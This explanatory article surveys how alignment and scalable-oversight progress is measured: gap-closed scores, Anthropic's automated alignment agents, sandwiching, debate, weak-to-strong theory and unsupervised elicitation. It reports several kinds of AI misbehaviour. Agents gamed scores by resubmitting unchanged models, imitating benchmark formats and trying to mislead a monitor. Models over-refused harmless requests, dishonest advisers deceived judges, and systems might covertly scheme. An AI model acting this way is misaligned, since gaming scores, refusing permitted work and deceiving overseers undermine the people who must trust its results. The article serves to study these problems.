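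The size of the improvement varied, however. In three-turn deception audits, the average rating fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.7, which closed 28% of the gap to a perfect rating of 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closed 86% of the gap, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. These percentages are rough because the steps on a ten-point rating scale may not be equal, but the deception audits suggest that the agents had solved less than four-fifths of the problem.

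A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard received a rating of 5.4 in the audits, about as good as the winner's. One from the very bottom, which had closed barely any of the headroom, received 8.1, which was worse than no training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not be able to produce further improvement in the audits, that such small models may be close to their limits, or that improvement may continue too slowly for an experiment with four methods per failure to detect.

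### The best of about 150 scores

Each reported score is the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflates it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The size of this bias depends on the noise in each score and how many methods score close to the best.

Suppose a failure has three benchmarks with 200 questions each, and a method raises accuracy from 50% to 80% on all of them. The method closes 0.60 of the headroom, with a standard error of about 0.03 from the choice of questions. If 150 methods were all equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.09 on average. If only 20 methods had a realistic chance of the highest score, the excess would be about 0.06. Shared mistakes would reduce the excess in both cases. A bias of this size can't explain an 82% result, but it is larger than the differences between the scores for power seeking,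 hallucination and concealing uncertainty.

Some agents tried to exploit this luck. Claude models reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its alignment failure, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

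The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the reviewers detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the reviewers caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose training methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

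Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. That is a severe handicap because a plan that fails to improve one of its benchmarks scores zero. An agent that gets a zero on its first attempt can try something else. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues also note that the researchers may not represent the best in the field.

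The choice of average matters too. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 68%. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* repeats only the 85% and the 20%, and describes the earlier PGR of 0.97 as a 97% success rate.

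The study supports the narrower claim that agents with a score to optimize can search through far more methods than people can. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Clubic contrasts the study with work by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who found that agents doing open-ended research dropped promising ideas too early and ignored outside feedback. Kapoor's team assessed only two papers written by agents, too few to settle how well agents do open-ended research. Headroom closed can't settle this either, because it can be measured only where a benchmark already exists.

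### A released model at 72%

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in Petri audits of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

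Chen and colleagues used a different formula here because models often start near the safe end on some failures, which could easily make a plain geometric mean zero. They took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. A score of 72% could therefore mean that all ten gaps closed by 72%, or that nine closed by 80% and one didn't close at all.

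The audits try to provoke misbehaviour and the judge rates the worst moment, so the 72% doesn't mean that the released model misbehaves in 28% of conversations. The figure also depends on the floor. The early version had already had some alignment training, and a worse starting model would have given both versions higher percentages.

Anthropic released a model well short of the ceiling, so it evidently doesn't require a perfect audit score for release. The score doesn't show whether the remaining 28% consists of minor lapses, disputable ratings or serious failures. If the released model's score were used as the ceiling instead, the agent's version would have closed about 90% of the gap, assuming both models improved on all ten failures.

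That 90% would overstate the agent's achievement, because the agent used the same audit to choose its best attempt, while Anthropic's own training also had to cover behaviour that the audit doesn't measure. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* also notes that the result doesn't show that the agent reproduced the whole safety process for a commercial model. Anthropic calls the agent's dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two served different purposes.

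### What a perfect score leaves out

A perfect score may be the wrong target even for the behaviour a benchmark covers, because some of the labels may be wrong. Chen and colleagues checked about 25 examples from each benchmark for wrong labels, but a sample of that size can contain no errors even if around 10% of all the labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong and the untrained model scores 50%, a model that always behaves correctly scores 95%, which closes only 90% of the headroom.

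A model can also approach the ceiling by becoming less useful, and one that refused everything might get a perfect score on many safety tests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt closed 48% of the gap across ten kinds of harm, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed their checks closed 22%.

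Failures without a benchmark are a bigger problem, because they don't affect the score at all. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the headroom on each of three benchmarks, so its overall score is 0.90. Researchers then discover a related failure, build a fourth benchmark for it, and find that the method closes only 0.05 of the headroom there. The score drops to 0.44, although the model hasn't changed.

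Anthropic described a real case in September 2026, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe, and the company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to optimize. They also didn't test whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The Indian Express's *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* concludes that the approach works only as far as the benchmarks reflect the goals of alignment, so people still have to build and maintain the benchmarks.

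The study chose measurable failures for a safety reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents work on problems that are hard to supervise, optimization tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reply that their experiment uses a benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix works. That helps with judging individual methods, but people still choose the benchmarks, and an agent's score can't reveal a failure they overlooked.

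## Sandwiching and debate: experts as the ceiling

Most of the experiments so far used answer keys or benchmarks to set the ceiling, and small models or AI agents stood in for people. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 while at the funder Open Philanthropy, uses real people. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts judge the results only at the end.

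Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, and doctors would check whether they had succeeded. The non-experts are in much the same position as a person in the target setting, because their assistant is capable but they can't be sure when it is right.

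In a gap-closed fraction for sandwiching, the experts' performance is the ceiling. The floor is less obvious, because it could be the performance of the non-experts alone or of the model alone.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter language model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. This second group had only five minutes per question so that they couldn't read the whole story, while the assistant had the full text.

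The experiment simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using published answers instead of expert judges. The table shows average accuracy for individual participants.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
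| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best method for the model alone was to have it reason through each question 20 times and have a scoring model pick the most promising attempt. People using the assistant still scored about ten points higher on both tests.

Bowman and colleagues didn't report a gap-closed fraction, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. With the unaided participant as the floor, people with the assistant closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. With the model's best score as the floor, they closed 40% and 37%. The choice of floor therefore changes which task shows more progress.

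The ceilings are also uncertain. No experts answered the MMLU questions, and the 90% is a guess at how well a committee of them would do. The QuALITY figure comes from people with unlimited time to read, so a participant given another half hour could have counted as an expert.

The floor also depends on who counts as a non-expert. Each group originally had five people, one of whom scored far higher alone than the others did (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they outperformed the model, and sandwiching requires non-experts who do worse than the model. That was reasonable, but including them would have raised the floors to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

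Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Some asked the assistant about each option in a separate conversation to catch inconsistencies. Nobody would see the correct answers in the target setting, but this feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

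Overconfidence is a bigger concern. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose to 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY. But of these answers with the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% were right on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. In Cotra's design, the non-experts decide for themselves when the model is reliable enough, so they need to know when they are wrong, and a gap-closed fraction based on accuracy doesn't measure whether they do.

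### One adviser or two

In debate, one of the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a judge decides. The judge therefore has help catching a model's mistakes, unlike a person chatting with one model. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, while the judge asks questions.

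In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Most were students from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had matched to the text. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the adviser.

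*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, with newer models as advisers and both people and models as judges. The table shows the judges' accuracy on questions with two possible answers.

| Judge and adviser | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge, human adviser (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
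| Human judge, GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judge, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (lower bound) |
| Model judge, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. In the exception, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of sessions.

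Khan and colleagues also made their advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one a separate model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This pattern is probably the best evidence for debate in these experiments, because if it continues, debate will become more valuable as models improve.

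An overseer who can leave some questions undecided can do better than the averages in the table. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. That is above the 89% ceiling, presumably because the discarded questions were harder.

### One result measured from three floors

Khan and colleagues applied the PGR formula to their model judges and found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap. Their ceiling is the same judge with access to the story, so the fraction measures how much of the benefit of reading the story the judge gets from a debate.

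For their human judges, the fraction depends much more on the choice of anchors. The fractions in the next table are calculated from the published accuracies, with the 88% for debate as the result. The table uses two ceilings because Khan and colleagues expect the true human ceiling to be above 89%, since they kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

| Floor | Fraction with ceiling at 89% | Fraction with ceiling at 100% |
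|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 60% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Judge with one adviser, 78% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Model's own answer, about 92.5% | 1.29 | −0.60 |

The last floor, the accuracy of a model judge that has the story, is above the 89% ceiling. The formula therefore gives debate a score of 1.29, even though judges would have been more accurate if they had accepted that model's answers.

The first row measures whether AI advice helps at all. The second is a better test of debate, because it measures what an opposing debater adds. The third matters to anyone who could trust the model without a debate. On these stories, trusting an honest model works better than judging a debate, so the case for debate depends on the risk that the model is dishonest.

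Consultancy fixes that risk at a particular level, because the adviser is wrong half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest human consultant. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% with an honest one, assuming equal numbers of each. If consultants had been honest 86% of the time, overall accuracy would have been 84%, the same as for debate. This is a rough calculation, because judges would probably trust a mostly honest consultant more and believe more of its lies. Michael and colleagues chose the even split as a worst case of training a model on human feedback when people can't tell true answers from false ones.

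Sampling error is also larger with the higher floor. For the human debates, the fraction is 0.80 when measured from chance and 0.54 when measured from consultancy. The second figure has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the ceiling is exact and the 250 sessions are independent.

### Missing information or missing ability

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information. With the text and enough time, they could answer about as well as the debaters. A judge lacks ability if they still can't answer after seeing everything. For example, someone who can't follow a mathematical proof gains little from a copy of it. Debaters can close an information gap by quoting the right lines, but quoting may not help a judge who lacks ability.

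Quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Compared with seeing both arguments and quotations, model judges did worse with only arguments and much better with only quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without confirmed quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Michael and colleagues defend the hidden story as a stand-in for harder problems. Language models draw on far more text than any supervisor could read, so future overseers will lack information too. Like the evidence on a hard scientific question, the stories were much too long to fit into a debate. Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. Hiding the text also makes the experiment easier to control, because judges can't rely on prior knowledge of a fictional story, and people who read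 it carefully can establish the correct answer.

This is a good defence for tasks where an overseer could understand the evidence but doesn't have time to find it. It doesn't extend to reasoning that the overseer can't follow. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize to differences in reasoning skill.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap. They used language models as judges and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was stronger than or as strong as the judges, for the advisers. In three of the nine tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the advisers could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge and advisers saw the same material, and often the only gap was that the judge was a weaker model.

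Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge working alone, but not the judge with the article. On the other tasks, it had little or no advantage over a weaker judge working alone. The fraction of the gap closed would therefore be positive on every task with consultancy as the baseline, but often close to zero on the tasks without hidden information if the baseline were the unaided judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser is often wrong.

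They remain optimistic for two reasons. They used models without further training, while the theory behind debate concerns debaters trained to win. They also suspect that companies train models mainly to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate unfamiliar to the models.

Results were more encouraging when the adviser chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. In debate, judges were slightly less likely than in consultancy to accept a correct choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one. Average accuracy can hide this difference if most of the adviser's choices are correct.

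### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bowman and colleagues' positive result has been hard to extend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two follow-up studies of people working with a language model. The second recruited more committed participants and let them check the model's claims with unrestricted internet search. In both studies, the more elaborate forms of help gave people no overall advantage over consulting a model that argued for its own answer. The paper suggests that beating a model is difficult when the model is very accurate. High model accuracy also leaves only a small gap to measure.

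Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people who already had opinions, including some sceptical of mainstream views, judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, a significantly better result than consultancy, which works out to closing about 19% of the gap to a perfect score. The paper reports several measures rather than a single fraction, including harmful changes of belief, how well confidence matched accuracy, and the correlation between judges' final verdicts and the truth, which was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy.

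*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also returns to gaps in ability. On tasks with verifiable answers, it compares debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the proposed answer, and finds that debate can help. The comparison with the answer alone is valuable because debate's advantage over consultancy could come entirely from the consultant's lies.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative alternative to debate, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step before a judge decides. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The weakest judge is the most relevant to overseeing a more capable system, but these results come from one pair of models. The paper excluded a second pair from this comparison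 because the judges for that pair didn't differ significantly in ability.

Differences in accuracy can be measured without a ceiling, but they still depend on a reliable floor. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) has two model judges discuss their verdicts and compares their first and final answers. Pairing a very small model with a much stronger one raised measured accuracy by as much as 0.317, while pairs of similar models gained at most 0.05. However, when the software couldn't read a model's first verdict, it recorded answer A. If that happened often, the starting score was too low, and part of the gain came only from the model formatting its later answer correctly. The experiment didn't save the responses needed to check this, and the paper says its debate results shouldn't count as a clean estimate of what deliberation adds.

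Sandwiching has also spread beyond multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without expertise in software development guide a model as it writes a requirements document for a program. The measure of success is how much the result still differs from what the model produces under an expert's supervision. This task is closer to Cotra's proposal than a quiz is, because users can't fully state what they want at the start, but it still requires an expert for comparison.

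Companies don't seem to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

### When no expert is better than the model

Once the model outperforms every available expert, experts can no longer serve as the ceiling. Suppose experts score 90%, the model alone scores 95% and non-experts working with it score 93%. With the model as the floor, the fraction is (93 − 95)/(90 − 95), or 0.40, even though the non-experts made the model's answers worse. If they had raised accuracy to 97%, the fraction would be −0.40. Models had arguably reached this point on QuALITY by 2024, since one with access to the story scored 92.5%, about the same as the estimated human ceiling.

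Hiding the story from the judge lets researchers continue the experiment however capable the debaters become, because the judge still lacks the text and people who have read it can still supply the correct answer. Researchers can also use mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. These tests can show how a weak judge copes with a very strong adviser, but only on questions that a person or computer can grade.

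Researchers can also run sandwiching experiments at a lower level of capability by using a weaker model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did. They can then create gaps of almost any size while people still know the answers. But the results may not transfer to human judges. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than model judges under every protocol, by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy.

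Cotra suggested two ways to continue with people. One is to give AI assistance to both experts and non-experts and see whether they produce equally good models. If they do, expertise no longer makes a difference, but both groups could still be accepting the same mistakes. The other is to wait for outcomes, for example by comparing a model that picks shares with one trained on what the market later did. That works only if the outcomes arrive soon enough and people can measure them without being deceived.

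Bowman and colleagues hope that techniques developed while experts can still check them will eventually work on the first attempt when experts no longer can. Success across many tasks and levels of expertise would support this hope, especially for models only slightly better than the best people. But advisers may also improve at deception. Michael and colleagues note that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed better strategies, and Khan and colleagues tested models already trained to be fairly honest. A protocol could therefore close most of the gap with these advisers and still fail with advisers who are better at deception.

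## Judging progress where no ground truth exists

Every fraction so far has depended on someone who knew the answers, either an expert or the people who built the dataset. In the target setting, nobody knows the answers. The table shows how this affects the three numbers used to calculate each kind of score.

| Score | Floor | Result | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Nobody can grade the supervisor | Nobody can grade the student | Nobody can train the ceiling model or grade it |
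| Headroom closed | Nobody can grade the untrained model | Nobody can grade the trained model | A perfect score, known in advance |
| Sandwiching | Nobody can grade the non-experts | Nobody can grade the non-experts with the model | No expert does better than the model |

Without ground truth, the ceiling in PGR is usually the first number that becomes unavailable, as Yang and colleagues found on OlympicArena. Headroom closed still has a ceiling, because a perfect score doesn't have to be measured, but this doesn't help if nobody can tell how far the model is from it.

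An overseer can still measure how often the student and supervisor disagree. If every question has two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so:

student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

Here d is the share of questions on which the student and its supervisor disagree, and q is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If they disagree on 20% of questions, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 points below its supervisor's to 20 points above. Comparing their answers is enough to measure d, but measuring q requires ground truth.

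### What a borrowed fraction assumes

Suppose a method has a PGR of 0.80 in the laboratory. To apply that figure to the target setting, a researcher must assume that the ceiling is above the floor there and that the method would close the same share of the gap. The method must also work without using correct answers to make decisions, such as when to stop training.

Even if all of this holds, a fraction of 0.80 doesn't give the student's accuracy, which is floor + 0.80 × (ceiling − floor). The student scores 84% if the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, but only 46% if the floor is 30% and the ceiling is 50%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system needs the accuracy, and can't calculate it from the fraction without the floor and ceiling, which nobody can measure.

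A low rate of disagreement between the student and its supervisor can show that a borrowed fraction is too high. Suppose the laboratory gap was 20 points, and the student disagreed with its supervisor on 20% of questions and was right in 90% of those cases. Its gain was 16 points, which gives the PGR of 0.80. If the student in the target setting disagrees on only 5% of questions, it can't gain more than 5 points, so its PGR across a gap of the same size is at most 0.25. A high rate of disagreement wouldn't confirm the borrowed fraction, because the student may be wrong when it disagrees.

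### Estimating the gain from disagreement

Under some conditions, disagreement does reveal the gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number, and measure both error and disagreement as average squared distances. They prove that:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

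The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The student chooses from a set of functions that contains every weighted average of its members, such as all linear functions of a fixed internal representation.
- The true function is in that set.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's answers, which in practice takes unlimited data.

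For example, suppose two photographs show the same 40-year-old woman. Because they show one person, the student always gives both the same age. The teacher guesses 42 and 50, so the closest the student can get to the teacher's guesses is 46 for both. The teacher's mean squared error is (2² + 10²)/2, or 52. The mean squared disagreement between student and teacher is (4² + 4²)/2, or 16. The student's mean squared error is 6², or 36, which equals 52 − 16.

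The proof is geometric. The student's answer is the point in its set nearest to the teacher's answer. Lines from that point to the teacher's answer and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

Now suppose the photographs show two different women, aged 42 and 50, and the student mistakes them for one person. The teacher is exactly right, and the student is off by four years on both. The disagreement is still 16, but now it measures how much worse the student is than the teacher. Neither the teacher's guesses nor the student's answers differ between the two cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart without knowing the women's ages.

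Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where larger networks taught smaller ones. It also happened when the larger network was the student and there was little pretraining data, because the larger network had then learned the worse representation. An overseer therefore can't rely on size to tell which model is stronger.

The theorem doesn't give a PGR either. If the student's set contains the true function, a ceiling model trained on unlimited correct labels makes no errors, so PGR calculated from squared error is at least the disagreement divided by the teacher's error. In the example with one woman, this lower bound is 16/52, or 0.31. An overseer would know the disagreement (16) but not the teacher's error (52), so they couldn't calculate the bound.

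On real data, including molecular properties and essay scores, the gains were close to the disagreement. Charikar and colleagues suggest using this to choose the teacher whose error minus disagreement is smallest. The rule found the best of eight teachers on two molecular datasets. On a third, it picked one whose student had an error of about 5.0, when another teacher's student had 3.8. The rule requires each teacher's true error, so it needs ground truth too. The bound can also fail badly with limited data. For one student it was −0.89, although the actual error was 1.39 and a squared error can't be negative.

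*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to other measures of error. The extended theorem still assumes that the student can represent the true function. It doesn't guarantee that every teacher will produce a significant gain, or that a lower loss will mean higher accuracy.

### Comparing what two models can represent

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict a student's performance from the models' internal activity. In their theory, a teacher makes mistakes because its representation can't express some patterns in the correct answers. The student copies only the mistakes that its own representation can express. This leads to a measure that needs no labels:

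1. Show both pretrained models the same unlabelled examples and record their internal activity.
2. Keep the patterns that vary most in each model.
3. Measure how much of what the student can express lies outside what the teacher can express.

A lower value should mean that the student ends up closer to the ceiling model.

Xue and colleagues compared the measure with students' actual errors, using 150 small networks as teachers on molecular tasks, 22 text-embedding models on moral judgments, and 28 language models on three of the original weak-to-strong language tasks. In all three experiments, rankings by the measure agreed well with rankings by actual error. Among the smaller language models, the measure tracked the student's errors even though the teacher's size predicted them poorly.

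Xue and colleagues needed ground truth to show that the measure predicts anything, and they also used it to choose settings. In the language model experiment, they tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best. This selection probably didn't produce the result, because even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6.

A more basic limit is that the measure ranks teachers for one student on one dataset and doesn't estimate PGR. It also requires a recording of the teacher's internal activity, which isn't available for a human supervisor.

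Xue and colleagues expect students to do better when the teacher's representation covers more of the student's. This appears to conflict with the theory of Dong and colleagues, who also studied how students learn from teachers and found that students recover more of the gap when they share fewer features with their teachers. The theories differ because the teacher's mistakes come mostly from noise in one and from missing knowledge in the other. An overseer would have to know which kind of mistake human supervisors make before using either result.

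In one of Xue and colleagues' worked examples, an overseer who measured disagreement on the training data would miss the student's gain, because the student reproduces the teacher's answers there almost perfectly. On new examples, the teacher's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. Their disagreement is 0.24, which exactly equals the reduction in error.

### Labels that a model makes consistent by itself

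Unsupervised elicitation removes the weak supervisor altogether. The method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose is called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It has a pretrained model label its own training data and looks for labels that fit together:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label from the labels already assigned.
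3. Fix contradictions. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, for example.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the overall score. If it doesn't, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search continues.
5. Train the model on the finished labels.

The score rises when the model can predict each label from all the others and falls with each contradiction. The table shows test accuracy for ICM, for training on correct labels, and for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone.

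| Task | CCS | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The last task, predicting a blogger's gender, is the closest to the target setting because the model is much better at it than people are. Human judges were right only 60% of the time. ICM closed 96% of the gap between their accuracy and that of a model trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues could calculate this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

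ICM also improved with model size. On the test of misconceptions, it did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4, which scored about the same on average as a version trained with human labels. A reward model for Claude Opus 4 assigned those scores, so the comparison rests on another model's ratings, not an answer key.

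Finding the labels takes no ground truth. Wen and colleagues adjusted the weight on predictability according to how fast the search ran, without looking at accuracy. They were at first so sceptical of the results that they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the answers deleted. But they needed correct answers to calculate the accuracies in the table. The CCS figures depend on ground truth even more, because they come from the best-scoring layer of the network and the better of two ways to read its output.

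Labels can be consistent with one another and still track the wrong property. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. In a case like this, the search can still produce coherent labels, and only someone who knows the intended answers can tell that it has failed.

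*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which such methods succeed if the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that produced the data well. Researchers can test whether this condition holds where they have correct answers, but in the target setting that is what they are trying to find out.

### Training only on easy questions

In easy-to-hard generalization, people label the questions they can answer, and a model trains on those labels and then attempts harder questions. A researcher could express the result as a gap-closed fraction, with the model's score on the hard questions before training as the floor and its score after training on hard labels as the ceiling. If those were 50% and 75%, and training on easy labels brought the model to 70%, the fraction would be 0.80. All three scores require answers to the hard questions,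 so the experiment works only with questions that are hard for the model or for some people but that somebody has already solved.

Labels for easy questions can also fit more than one rule. For example, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a careful person would believe" produce the same labels. The two rules differ only on questions that mislead careful people, which nobody can label correctly.

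*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on data with a second, more noticeable pattern. All of them became less accurate when that pattern was very easy for the model to pick up. In one test, the methods were supposed to label online comments for sexual explicitness, but all but one produced labels that matched general toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

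The paper suggests that sycophancy is more salient to a language model than punctuation or verb tense, and so more likely to displace truth. If so, these methods are weakest where an overseer would most want to use them, in cases where the overseer can't check an answer and one that flatters their beliefs can look true.

### How proxies can add up to a false assurance

Evidence of alignment progress is meant to help developers decide whether to deploy a new AI system. To make that decision, they need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system isn't covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a confident assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to sabotage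 the work.

Developers can't safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Deciding how far to trust a PGR is a task of this kind.

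Later studies or practical use often reveal a study's mistakes. In alignment, an overly optimistic mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because they may not resemble human mistakes and partly because reviewers will have much more work to read. They also expect agents to start inventing the metrics. People devised PGR, which agents then optimized. If agents devise its successor, any flaw in the new metric will affect all the research that uses it.

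The argument also concerns how evidence is combined. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is scheming, and runs ten studies. Each would always give a reassuring result if the system were safe, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. If they all depend on one shared assumption, and so succeed or fail together, they count as a single study and the probability falls only to 1 in 3. Treating them as independent would then make the assessment far too confident, even if each study were correct on its own terms.

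Gap-closed scores can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Ten experiments on ten datasets may all assume that students won't imitate human supervisors more closely than they imitate small models. If that assumption is wrong, it undermines all ten results, even if every PGR is high.

### Testing on cases with hidden answers

Bowkis and colleagues cite a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that are hard to supervise. They reply that the usual example, good writing, is something people can judge fairly reliably, so it provides little evidence about tasks they misjudge.

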